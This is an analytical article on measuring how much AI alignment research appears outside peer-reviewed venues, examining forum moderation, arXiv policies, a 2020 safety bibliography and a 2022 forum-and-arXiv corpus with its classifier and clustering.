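# Measuring how much of the alignment literature lies outside peer-reviewed venues

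## What counts as alignment literature and as peer review

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and how to prevent harm from systems that don't. The field developed in universities, in companies and on internet forums, and researchers still publish in all three settings. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes ideas moving through preprints, conference papers, a curated forum, talks, half-public notes and instant messages.

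It is hard to say how much of this writing has passed peer review, and there appears to be no agreed figure. A work is peer-reviewed if a journal or a conference's archival proceedings (the permanent published record of its papers) accepted it after referees assessed it. Much other writing has been checked in some way, but the checks vary considerably between venues.

### Forums

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning where AI has become a main subject. Moderators read a new user's first post before it appears, and they have likened that post to a job application. Established users can publish immediately, and moderators mostly step in when they think something has gone wrong. Readers then vote and comment. Many of the recent rules concern text from language models. LessWrong at first barred newcomers from submitting any, and later rules require authors to put it in a labelled block.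 Moderators can enforce all of these rules without checking a proof or rerunning an experiment.

The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and AI risk is among its subjects. An administrator checks a newcomer's first post for spam and breaches of the site's norms, but the standard for posting is otherwise deliberately low. In *Guide to norms on the Forum*, Lizka told users that they need no expertise or accreditation to post and that rough writing is fine. *How to use the Forum*, an older guide, invites anything from quick ideas to polished research. That range matters when deciding whether to count each post as one "work".

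The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Its makers announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*. It succeeded the Agent Foundations Forum of about 2015, and the team behind LessWrong runs it. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of answers from 2021, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people. Members post without review and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The team is likely to offer membership only once several members are excited about a person's work, so working on alignment for a living is not enough on its own.

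Posts by people who aren't members of the AI Alignment Forum go into a submission queue. According to the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, it decides within three days whether to accept a post, and rejected authors get at least one sentence of explanation. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there whatever the outcome.

Alignment Forum posts fall outside peer review on the definition above, although the 2021 answers use the phrase, in quotation marks, for the forum's voting system. Voting does resemble peer review in that people who know the subject rate the work, and their ratings affect who sees it. But voters write no reports and may not have read the whole post, and the author can leave every objection unanswered without losing the publication. Members can also post without any prior check of the work, since the forum has vetted only the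 author. Outsiders can't easily inspect that vetting. A LessWrong post, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, complained that the process was not public and probably missed people who deserved a place. In the same discussion, someone who had helped set up the forum explained that almost every researcher consulted beforehand had been unwilling to join an open forum, because open forums were usually so poor. That is a good reason to restrict membership, but it does not mean that referees review the posts.

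### Laboratory sites and arXiv

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish research on their own websites. Colleagues inside the company may have criticized this work severely, but no outside editor could have rejected it. After publication, the only further check is what other researchers choose to write about it.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, and it may or may not pass peer review later. The most important server here is arXiv, which appeals to authors because it is fast. Scientific American reported that a paper typically appears there within a day, while authors at traditional journals frequently wait half a year or more.

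arXiv does screen what it receives. Someone new to a subject category may need an endorsement from an established author, who confirms that the paper suits the category and has no duty to verify it. Then come the moderators. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's own account of the job, they make quick checks, and if a submission looks acceptable the moderator does nothing and it goes up. In a discussion that AIhub (2020) published, a participant involved in this screening said that a suitable paper makes a scientific claim, offers some evidence and has citations, but "we are not doing a full review". The same speaker had noticed companies and laboratories posting papers that, as far as anyone could tell, they had never submitted anywhere else.

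ArXiv also does not normally take opinion pieces, proposals for future research or very short work, according to *Policies for specific content types*. Much forum writing fits one of those descriptions. A corpus (the set of works that a study counts, fixed by its inclusion rules) drawn from arXiv alone will miss such writing however carefully the researchers search. Its coverage (how completely it captures the kind of work it is meant to contain) may be excellent for preprints but poor for alignment research as a whole.

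A recent rule change also affects counts by year. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review (survey) articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, and that ordinary research papers were unaffected. So from late 2025, alignment surveys and position papers in that category should already be reviewed when they reach arXiv. Unreviewed ones will have gone to forums or company sites, or will not have been posted at all. If the unreviewed part of arXiv shrinks after that date, the new rule could explain some of the decline even if researchers seek review no more often than before.

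CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors can now also be suspended for a year if they submit a paper containing unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist. This, too, catches a certain kind of carelessness, but a wrong argument with real references would pass.

### Conferences, workshops and journals

In most sciences, journals run peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to referees, the authors revise it, and the exchange may go several rounds with no fixed end. After publication, the journal can issue corrections or retract the paper. Some alignment papers appear in journals, particularly those that touch on philosophy or policy, but machine learning researchers mostly submit to conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

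These conferences do the job that journals do in other fields. Authors submit complete papers by a deadline, several referees assess each one, the authors reply, and a senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. The accepted papers form the proceedings. This suits a fast-moving field because everybody knows when decisions will come. Handling papers in batches also lets the organisers recruit referees from among the people submitting, which makes it easier to find enough of them. Because the leading conferences are selective, employers value acceptance at one much as other fields value a good journal article. Counting only journals as peer-reviewed would therefore misclassify much of the field's refereed work.

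Conference review can be hasty. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had area chairs flag low-quality reviews, including placeholders, and warned that reviewers who failed to respond could have their own papers rejected without review. "Peer-reviewed" therefore means only that a paper went through review, and a count of accepted papers cannot measure how well the reviewers did their job.

A workshop paper counts as outside the peer-reviewed literature unless it was accepted into archival proceedings after refereeing. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference. Their organisers often send papers to referees, but the review tends to be lighter, and many workshops keep no archival proceedings so that authors can submit the same paper to a conference or journal later. Acceptance at a workshop does not generally satisfy arXiv's new rule for review articles and position papers. At some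 workshops, specialists in a narrow subject may well read a paper more carefully than an overloaded conference referee would. But two people counting papers need to apply the rule in the same way, and acceptance into refereed archival proceedings is easier to check than how carefully a paper was read.

A document's format doesn't show whether it was peer reviewed. ICLR's *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* introduced a track for blog posts that reproduce, extend or explain published results, so a blog post can be part of a conference. A paper on a company's website can look like a journal article even though no outside referee has seen it.

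### The outside share and the choices behind it

The outside share of a corpus is the fraction of its works that had not passed peer review by a stated date. In symbols,

$$S(t)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C} w_i\,u_i(t)}{\sum_{i\in C} w_i}$$

where $C$ is the corpus, $i$ runs over the works in it, $w_i$ is the weight of a work, and $u_i(t)$ is 1 if the work had not passed peer review by date $t$ and 0 if it had. With every weight set to 1, this is just the number of unreviewed works divided by the number of works. Somebody has to make four choices before the formula gives a number: which works belong in $C$, what counts as one work, what the weights are, and which date to use for $t$.

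An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on these definitions. Suppose a field has produced 100 works: 40 forum posts, 10 laboratory web publications, 30 preprints and 20 peer-reviewed papers. If each work counts once, 80% of them lie outside peer-reviewed venues.

If journals and conferences later accept 12 of the 30 preprints and nothing else changes, 68 works remain outside and the share is 68%. The share for a fixed corpus tends to fall over time because papers gain acceptance far more often than they lose it. This can make comparisons between years misleading. A paper from last year has had less time to get through review than one from five years ago, so checking both years' papers on the same day will show more unreviewed work in the recent year even if authors' habits have not changed. A fairer comparison gives each year's papers the same amount of time to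 get through review. The delay also affects a single total for all years, because a large part of the corpus in a fast-growing field is always recent.

The choice of which works to include has a bigger effect here. Without the forum posts, 60 works remain, of which 28 (10 laboratory publications and 18 preprints) are outside peer-reviewed venues, so the share drops to 47%. Either corpus is defensible, since a person who wants to know where alignment ideas appear will want the posts, while a person comparing alignment with another branch of computer science may prefer to compare papers with papers. Including posts also requires deciding which ones to count. Kirchner and colleagues counted Alignment Forum posts as alignment research but used some 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline for comparison, and a different choice would greatly change the size of their corpus. The mix of venues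 also depends on how alignment research is defined. They described it as work dedicated to ensuring that AI benefits humans, which is broad enough to include governance, and a narrower definition would give a different mix.

Incomplete coverage can cause a similar shift unintentionally. If the person counting means to include all 40 posts but finds only 20, the corpus has 80 works, 48 of them outside peer-reviewed venues, and the share is 60%.

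The measured share depends on what counts as one work. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, every new post there automatically goes up on LessWrong as well. Suppose all 40 invented posts began on the Alignment Forum and somebody collects records from both sites without matching them. The corpus grows from 100 records to 140, of which 108 are outside peer-reviewed venues, and the share outside rises from 68% to 77% with no new work. Counting a preprint and its later conference version separately likewise puts one piece of research in both categories. The sensible rule is to merge them and count the result as peer-reviewed. It is less clear how to count a series of ten posts that its author later condenses into one paper, or a short post that announces a long one.

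The last choice is how much weight to give each work. Counting every work once gives a quick idea on a forum the same weight as a paper that took a team a year. Suppose instead that a forum post has a weight of 1 and any other work has a weight of 4. If all 40 posts are back in the corpus, each counted once, and the 12 preprints are accepted, the total weight is 40 + 4 × 60 = 280. The weight outside peer-reviewed venues is 40 + 4 × 28 = 152, or 54% of the total.

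The result must lie between 47% and 100%, because it is a weighted average of the share among posts (all of them outside) and the share among everything else (28 of 60). Giving posts less weight moves the result towards 47%, and leaving them out is the same as giving them zero weight. Giving them more weight moves it towards 100%. If a post counts twice as much as a paper, the result is 77%, the same figure that the accidental double counting produced. Weighting by length would normally favour papers. Weighting by influence might not, since a much-cited forum post could outweigh several papers that few people read.

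## The 2020 bibliography of transformative AI safety research

A bibliography from December 2020 is a good first test of the formula because its compilers recorded each work's publication type. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Riedel and Deibel presented a library of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They intended it to help donors see what each safety organisation had produced, and hoped that others would build on it. Kirchner and colleagues later used it as a starting list for their own corpus. Riedel worked on it as a side project and said that neither compiler had technical expertise in the field.

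### What got in

The hardest condition to meet was motivation. A work had to be done directly because of the challenge of making transformative AI (TAI) turn out well, and it had to contribute something substantive to that challenge. Riedel and Deibel left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about TAI. The paper didn't have to mention TAI, because Riedel and Deibel wanted to include researchers at institutions where colleagues would find such talk too strange. A work also needed real content on safety, an intended audience of researchers, and a minimum of seriousness, but it didn't have to be peer-reviewed.

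Anything on arXiv automatically passed the seriousness condition, whereas a blog post had to have become notable among researchers first. The database could therefore include a weak preprint but exclude an equally weak post, and posts make up a smaller share of the database than of what researchers wrote.

Motivation is hard to judge from outside. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel co-authored, used the library as one of eleven tests of text classification. Crowd workers were given the written conditions and 50 labelled examples, and five of them voted on each of 100 randomly chosen works. Their F1 score was 0.609. F1 combines the share of accepted works that really belong with the share of belonging works that are accepted, and a perfect score is 1. Giving every work the most common label scores 0.344, and the language model GPT-3 scored 0.656. Alex and colleagues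 attribute the workers' poor result to their lack of expertise in AI safety, which probably explains a large part of it. But the reference answers were the judgments of two self-described non-experts, so another pair of compilers might well have drawn the line elsewhere.

Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of works in traditional formats, dated 2016 to 2020, from 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety. These organisations ranged from university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) to companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The bibliography has about 360 such items and about 570 others, which are older, come from other organisations, or appeared only on the web. Coverage of this second group, which includes every blog and forum post, is less complete. Riedel and Deibel left web content out of most of their analysis because they considered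 their coverage of it too haphazard.

### From item types to an outside share

Riedel and Deibel gave each work an item type. The last column below applies the definition of peer review from the previous section.

| Item type | How Riedel and Deibel defined it | Peer-reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | In a peer-reviewed academic journal | Yes |
| Conference paper | In a conference's peer-reviewed proceedings | Yes |
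| Manuscript | On a preprint server or meant for academic publication, with no peer review | No |
| White paper | Endorsed by an academic or policy institution, with no external peer review | No |
| Web content | Blog and forum posts, wikis, press releases | No |
| Thesis | Accepted by a university graduate programme | No |
| Book | Editorial review at a publishing house | No |
| Book section | Part of a book | Usually not |
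| Magazine or newspaper article | Editorial review | No |

Riedel gave a total for web content in a comment under the announcement. The database had 358 web items, and 161 of them were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. That leaves 197 from everywhere else on the web, such as company sites and personal blogs. Dividing 358 by the roughly 930 items in the database gives 38%, and forum posts alone come to 17%. (Both percentages are calculations from the published counts.)

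The 38% figure is too low as a measure of the share outside peer-reviewed venues, because its numerator excludes manuscripts and white papers. The calculation therefore treats a preprint that no referee has seen as if it had appeared in a journal. Riedel and Deibel described manuscripts as the only traditional type without "peer or editorial review", which in effect accepts an institution's endorsement of its own white paper as a review, though it doesn't meet the definition above.

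For their benchmark, Alex and colleagues released 50 randomly chosen items from the library, with labels and item types, under the name *tai safety research*. The library also contains works that Riedel and Deibel considered and rejected, which make up 22 of the 50. The 28 accepted works consist of 8 web items, 6 manuscripts, 2 white papers, 7 conference papers and 5 journal articles. So 16 of the 28, or 57%, were outside peer-reviewed venues, twice as many as the web items alone. This percentage is again a calculation, and with only 28 works its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 73%.

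Some of the item types in the sample are also questionable. One "conference paper" comes from the proceedings of a workshop on AI safety, and one "journal article" appeared in IEEE Spectrum, which is a magazine. Counting both as outside peer-reviewed venues would raise the total to 18 of 28, or 64%. Another conference paper has no venue listed, only an arXiv link. An essay on its author's personal website is labeled "manuscript" when "web content" would fit better, but this doesn't affect the outside share because both types are unreviewed.

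The sample also casts some doubt on the 38%, because 3 of its 11 web items are rejects. If Riedel's 358 covered the whole library, rejects included, then only about 260 of them would belong in the database, and web content would make up 28% of it. If all 358 had passed the test, the 38% is correct. In that case, applying the proportion of unreviewed works among the sample's traditional items (8 of 20) to the database's other 570 or so items puts the overall outside share at about 63%. A reasonable guess is that somewhat more than half of the database had not passed peer review by December 2020, but the sample is too small to rule out somewhat less than half.

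### The change between 2019 and 2020

Riedel and Deibel divided the works into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety", which covers subjects such as forecasting and governance. In technical safety, the number of traditional-format papers from their 17 safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop they couldn't explain. Across all organisations, the number fell only from 92 to 82. By subtraction, papers with no link to a safety organisation rose from 19 to 32, although Riedel and Deibel found these mostly by going through review articles, and their coverage was poor.

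If web content is included, the count rises from 2019 to 2020 instead of falling. Riedel and Deibel reported "125 such papers in 2019 and 161 in 2020". (This 161 is a different count from the 161 forum posts above.) It isn't clear what "such papers" refers to. The preceding figures in their list were for all organisations, so the new totals probably are too, with web items added to the 92 and 82. But they could cover only safety organisations, or count only web items. The table shows web content's share of technical safety work under each interpretation.

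| What the totals 125 and 161 count | Web share, 2019 | Web share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats, all organisations | 33 of 125 (26%) | 79 of 161 (49%) |
| Both formats, safety organisations only | 52 of 125 (42%) | 111 of 161 (69%) |
| Web items only, set beside traditional papers from all organisations | 125 of 217 (58%) | 161 of 243 (66%) |

The last row seems unlikely because it would mean that at least 286 of the 358 web items dated from just two years. In the released sample, only 3 of the 8 accepted web items date from those years, and the other 5 are from 2018. We can't tell from the sample which of the first two rows is correct, but a recount of the released spreadsheet by year and item type could settle it.

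The web share rises in every row, which could mean that technical safety research was moving from conferences to forums. Riedel and Deibel mentioned this possibility but declined to endorse it. They had no systematic way of choosing posts, so the increase from 33 web items to 79 may only mean that they noticed more posts in 2020. They also pointed out that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. The web shares in the table leave out unreviewed manuscripts and white papers, so none of them measures the full share of work outside peer-reviewed venues.

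Most of the fall in traditional papers was in conference papers, so the pandemic may have disrupted conferences, but conference papers on meta safety increased. The compilers may also have missed recent papers, because they found papers by asking organisations for lists and searching existing reviews. These sources leave out papers that researchers haven't yet reported to their organisations or that came out after the reviews, which lowers the count for the latest year. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but it should also have reduced the count for meta safety, which didn't fall.

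Their dating rule has the opposite effect. They dated preprints by first appearance and published articles by publication, so a preprint moves to a later year when a journal or conference publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but counts as a 2020 work. By 2020, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) kept most of its research private. Apart from some blog posts, all of its 2020 works in the database were preprints from several years earlier that had since been published.

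To see how this affects a count by year, suppose researchers post 100 preprints every year, and journals publish 50 of them exactly one year later. A count made at the end of 2020 would include 150 works dated 2020, made up of that year's 100 preprints and 50 articles first posted as preprints in 2019. It would include only 100 works dated 2019, made up of 50 preprints that journals never published and 50 articles first posted in 2018. Output would seem to rise by half from 2019 to 2020, and the share outside journals would rise from 50% to 67%, even though researchers' behaviour had not changed. Riedel and Deibel knew about this bias and accepted it, because the alternative was to look up by hand when each published article had first appeared as a preprint.

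The dating rule should have made 2020 look like a better year than 2019, which makes the recorded fall in technical papers harder to explain. The works in this database would also need to be redated before it could be used safely to compare the share of work outside peer-reviewed venues from year to year.

### Steinhardt's objection

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that the list leaned heavily towards large organisations. He compared two 2019 papers whose first author was Dan Hendrycks. The database included AugMix, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted a paper on common corruptions and perturbations, which had none. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for that year by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought that this bias hurt junior PhD students most.

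Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, and if anything towards small ones, since they were more likely to answer emails. He agreed that he had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers and that this was unfair to them. Steinhardt suggested following citation trails and checking authors' personal web pages. Riedel and Deibel had already found that both methods took too long for the number of new papers they produced, and that following citation trails also required technical knowledge the two compilers lacked.

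The two then disagreed about which papers belonged in the database. Riedel added the missing papers that Steinhardt had named, but expected to drop them at the next review because he thought people would have written them anyway for near-term reasons. Steinhardt answered that the compilers would then have to drop about half of DeepMind's papers too, since they covered almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to the papers in question. He suspected that judging motivation led the compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. If MIRI had worked on verification (proving that a neural network will behave within set limits) and received little attention from academics, he argued, the compilers would surely have included its papers, so they should not exclude university papers on the same subject that had succeeded in getting other researchers to join in.

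Riedel accepted much of this. He said that MIRI would probably have explained the link to TAI in its papers, which would have helped a layman see it, or might have misled him into seeing a link that wasn't there. He would lean towards resolving such inconsistencies by excluding all the papers concerned, including the hypothetical MIRI ones. That approach is at least consistent, and Steinhardt said it made him less worried about bias against younger researchers. Steinhardt still thought that early papers which opened up an important line of work should count. Riedel liked the idea but couldn't apply it, because he couldn't identify those papers without expert help.

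Steinhardt seems right that the database treated similar papers differently depending on who had written them. This affects the share of work outside peer-reviewed venues, since machine learning papers from universities mostly go to conferences. If the 358 web items are all accepted works, a hundred extra conference papers would lower web content from 38% of the database to 35%, and a hundred extra posts would raise it to 44%. Nobody has counted how many papers or posts were missing, but Riedel and Deibel said that recording every blog post on the subject would have been infeasible.

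## The 2022 corpus of forum posts and arXiv papers, and its five clusters

Riedel and Deibel recorded the publication type of every work in their 2020 bibliography but had no systematic way of finding forum posts. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem for the Alignment Forum by downloading all of it. Their June 2022 corpus includes every post except those tagged as events, so nobody had to judge which posts were notable. But the team didn't record which papers had passed peer review, so its counts show where alignment research appeared but can't be used to measure how much of it was peer-reviewed.

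### What the corpus contains

The team collected eight kinds of text that it treated as alignment research. The total and the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Texts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 35.3% |
| Pages from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 21.9% |
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 | 11.7% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 9.6% |
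| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | 8.1% |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 6.9% |
| Reports and papers not on arXiv | 372 | 6.1% |
| Books | 23 | 0.4% |
| Total | 6,062 | 100% |

For comparison, the team also collected 28,252 LessWrong posts (28,259 in the paper's running text), 1,679 papers from neighbouring parts of AI research and 1,000 papers that matched a search for "quantum". None of these count towards the total.

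The corpus automatically included every Alignment Forum post, but the team selected the arXiv papers. It started from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, added papers from two other bibliographies, the Alignment Newsletter (a digest of new research) and its own searches, then removed anything that wasn't about alignment. The team's summary of the project for LessWrong readers, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, describes this step as very conservative, because the team wanted as few irrelevant papers as possible. The corpus therefore includes borderline forum posts but not borderline papers, which raises the forum's share.

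The blog count also needs care, because the team chose blogs it considered relevant and included all the text it found on them. MIRI's website supplied 479 of the 1,326 pages, and Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness, supplied 278. The newsletter summaries describe other people's papers, some of which are also in the corpus. Excluding summaries, transcripts and wiki entries, which mostly report or explain research published elsewhere, reduces the corpus to 4,566 texts and raises the Alignment Forum's share from 35% to 47%.

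The corpus did not include the Effective Altruism Forum. This omission probably matters most for governance, which people discuss there a good deal. A contributor later announced, in the comments under the LessWrong summary, an update to the collection code that added the forum.

### The forum's share under three definitions

Kirchner and colleagues based most of their analysis on the Alignment Forum and arXiv alone, because these were the two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other and their format suited automated analysis. Later they added 4,621 arXiv papers that a classifier had picked out. The forum's share changes a great deal between these versions of the corpus. (All percentages in the table are calculations.)

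| Corpus | Works | Alignment Forum's share | Lowest possible outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum and hand-picked arXiv papers | 2,845 | 75% | 75% |
| All alignment sources | 6,062 | 35% | 82% |
| Alignment Forum, hand-picked arXiv papers and classifier's additions | 7,466 | 29% | 29% |

In all three rows, the forum's share leaves out arXiv papers that had not passed peer review, so it is not the total share of the literature outside peer-reviewed venues.

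The last column gives the minimum share of each corpus outside peer review, on the assumption that every arXiv paper and all 372 reports and papers from elsewhere had passed review and nothing else had. This assumption is surely too generous, so the real shares are higher. If half of those papers and reports had passed, the outside shares would be 88%, 91% and 64%. In the second row, the forum accounts for only 35% of the works, but at least 82% must lie outside peer review because the blogs, wikis, transcripts, summaries and books do too.

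In the third row, the share outside peer-reviewed venues could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. Adding papers made the corpus more complete but also made review status more important, and nobody had recorded that status.

Even the lower limits depend on the assumption that each post is a separate piece of research. The team observed that authors often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. Suppose that 200 posts (an invented number) only announced arXiv papers already in the corpus. Merging each post with its paper would lower the forum's share in the first row from 75% to 73%, so this kind of duplication would have to be very common to change the share much.

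A few people also wrote a large part of the forum material. Most researchers in the corpus had fewer than five works, while six had more than 60. Stuart Armstrong is listed as an author of at least 239, about one in thirteen of the works the team sorted into clusters. Posts usually had one or a few authors, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60. Until 2019, not every forum user could add co-authors. Counting the people who contributed to each venue, rather than the works, would probably give arXiv a much larger share.

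### The papers missing after 2019

The team's first chart of publications by year showed Alignment Forum posts rising steeply and arXiv papers falling sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the drop in papers came from their data collection, not from researchers abandoning papers for posts. A reply under the LessWrong summary explained that many of the lists they had taken arXiv papers from dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them. The forum download ran to March 2022, so only the arXiv data was incomplete for recent years.

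To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories after seeing labelled examples. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers. The negative examples were the 1,679 other arXiv papers that those 707 cited. (Following citations outwards from a starting list is known as snowballing, and people normally use it to enlarge a corpus. Here it supplied papers for comparison.)

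The classifier didn't read the papers as a person would. It worked from an embedding of each one: a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. The embeddings in this study have 768 numbers. Logistic regression, the method that the team used, gives each of those numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

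$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until alignment papers tend to score high and the cited papers low. The team trained on 80% of the papers and kept 20% for testing, about 141 alignment papers and 336 cited ones.

The result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen alignment paper scores higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. For example, if two alignment papers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two cited papers score 0.6 and 0.2, the alignment paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

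Kirchner and colleagues called this good performance, which seems generous for a classifier that ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. But the test was hard, because papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment in subject, and some of the supposed negatives may have been alignment papers that the bibliographies had missed. The team also tried the classifier on the 1,000 quantum papers, which it rejected, and on Alignment Forum posts, which it mostly accepted even though it had trained only on arXiv papers. Quantum papers are easy to reject, so the result on the posts is better evidence. It suggests that the classifier had learned something about alignment as a subject, and not just the writing style of one group of academics.

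The team then collected and scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section since it opened, and kept those that scored above 75%. It chose that threshold by looking at how forum posts scored and by inspecting individual papers. The match with the AUC of 0.75 is a coincidence. With the 4,621 accepted papers in the chart, the fall disappeared and the number of arXiv papers rose about as quickly as the number of forum posts.

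### How many of the 4,621 papers belong?

The classifier found more than six times as many papers as the team had gathered from several bibliographies. Some of the extra papers must be about alignment, since the bibliographies were out of date and deliberately strict. But the AUC can't show how many are false positives, because it measures how well the classifier ranks papers across all thresholds. The number of false positives depends on the threshold used and on how rare alignment papers are in the arXiv section.

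When alignment papers are rare, a classifier that wrongly accepts only a small share of other papers can still produce mostly false positives. As an invented example, suppose the section held 50,000 papers, of which 3,000 were about alignment, and the classifier accepted 60% of the alignment papers and 6% of the rest. It would accept 1,800 alignment papers and 2,820 others, so 61% of the 4,620 accepted papers would be false positives.

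For the same reason, a paper that scores 75% can have a much lower chance than that of being about alignment. The scores reflect the mix of papers used in training, about 30% of which were alignment papers. If alignment papers make up only 5% of the whole section, a paper that scores exactly 75% has roughly a 27% chance of being one, provided that the other papers resemble the cited papers used in training. Many of them probably look less like alignment research than those cited papers, which would raise the chance. It would also be higher for papers that score well above the threshold.

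The dataset's maintainers themselves couldn't verify that papers scoring over 75% were about alignment, according to documentation in O'Connell's *add loader script*, a later change to the dataset's files. They marked papers as positive only after labelling them by hand, left the rest "unlabeled", and supplied full text only for the positive ones. The loading script in the same change skips entries with no text, so anyone who used it would apparently have got a corpus without the unverified papers.

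The next table shows how the Alignment Forum's share of the 7,466 works would change if some of the additions didn't belong and were removed.

| Proportion of the 4,621 papers that are about alignment | Forum's share after removing the others |
|---|---|
| All | 29% |
| Half | 41% |
| A quarter | 53% |
| None | 75% |

Forum posts would outnumber arXiv papers if fewer than about 31% of the additions belonged. In the invented figures above, 39% belong, but a slightly higher error rate could easily bring that below 31%. Checking 200 randomly chosen additions by hand would take modest work and greatly improve the estimate, giving the proportion to within about seven percentage points.

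There are errors in the other direction too. The team searched only one section of arXiv, so it missed alignment papers listed solely under machine learning or language. It is also unclear whether the 4,621 include any of the original 707. If all 707 were among them, the forum's share would be 32% instead of 29%.

False positives could also have produced part of the rise in the corrected chart. AI research grew quickly in these years, so a classifier that wrongly accepts a fixed percentage of ordinary AI papers would accept more of them each year even if alignment research didn't grow. The original fall was almost certainly an artefact of old lists, but the corrected chart doesn't reliably show how fast alignment papers increased. A yearly outside share calculated from either chart would be unreliable.

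### How the clustering worked

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted to identify the subfields of the research. People in the field disagreed about how to divide it, so the team used clustering, which groups similar texts without predefined labels. The team clustered the original forum posts and arXiv papers before adding what the classifier found.

The embeddings came from SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER is designed for scientific papers, and its training used citations so that papers linked by citation tend to receive similar embeddings. The model takes a title followed by an abstract. Many forum posts don't have an abstract, so for posts the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

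It then applied k-means, a standard clustering method. The user chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the program starts with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the texts assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the total squared distance between texts and their centres as small as possible:

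$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in G_j}\lVert x_i-m_j\rVert^2$$

where $G_j$ is a group, $m_j$ is its centre and $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$.

For example, if each text had only one number, four texts might sit at 1, 2, 9 and 10. To sort them into two groups, the procedure could start with centres at 1 and 2. The text at 1 joins the first centre's group, and the other three join the second's. Each centre then moves to the average of its group, so the first stays at 1 and the second moves to 7. The text at 2 is now nearer to 1 than to 7, so it switches groups. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and no text changes group again. The same steps work with 768 numbers per text, but the arithmetic takes longer.

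The team used another method, UMAP, to draw the texts on a flat map, since 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly. UMAP is designed to keep texts that are neighbours in the full space close together on the map. A reader of the LessWrong summary worried that the team had clustered the flattened map and so lost information. The reply was that the clustering used all 768 dimensions and the map only displayed the result. This is why the coloured groups overlap a little at the edges, which k-means on two dimensions would not allow.

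### The five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues set $k$ to five, looked at who had written most in each cluster, proposed labels, and then checked the labels against each cluster's most common words. The table's last column gives the venue where they found that each cluster's work tended to appear.

| Cluster | Works | Subject | Most prolific authors | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reward | Levine, Abbeel | arXiv |
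| Alignment foundations | 988 | Clear concepts and formal theory for the field | Armstrong, Garrabrant | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Steinhardt, Hendrycks | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions about advanced AI | Kokotajlo, Dafoe | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and stopping AI from acting against them | Armstrong, Byrnes | Alignment Forum |

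Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. This is plausible because a forum post can set out a half-finished idea about what an agent is, whereas an experiment with results fits the form of a conference paper. Much early theoretical work also consists of short proposals of the kind arXiv rejects.

The paper shows the split within each cluster as a bar chart without printed values, but the totals limit how large arXiv's share can be. Agent and tool alignment together have 1,160 works, and the corpus had only 707 hand-picked arXiv papers. ArXiv papers can therefore make up at most 61% of the two clusters, and at least 453 of the works must be forum posts. (This calculation assumes the published counts are correct, but they have a problem, discussed below.) The two clusters could therefore lean towards arXiv even if the forum had a great deal of applied work.

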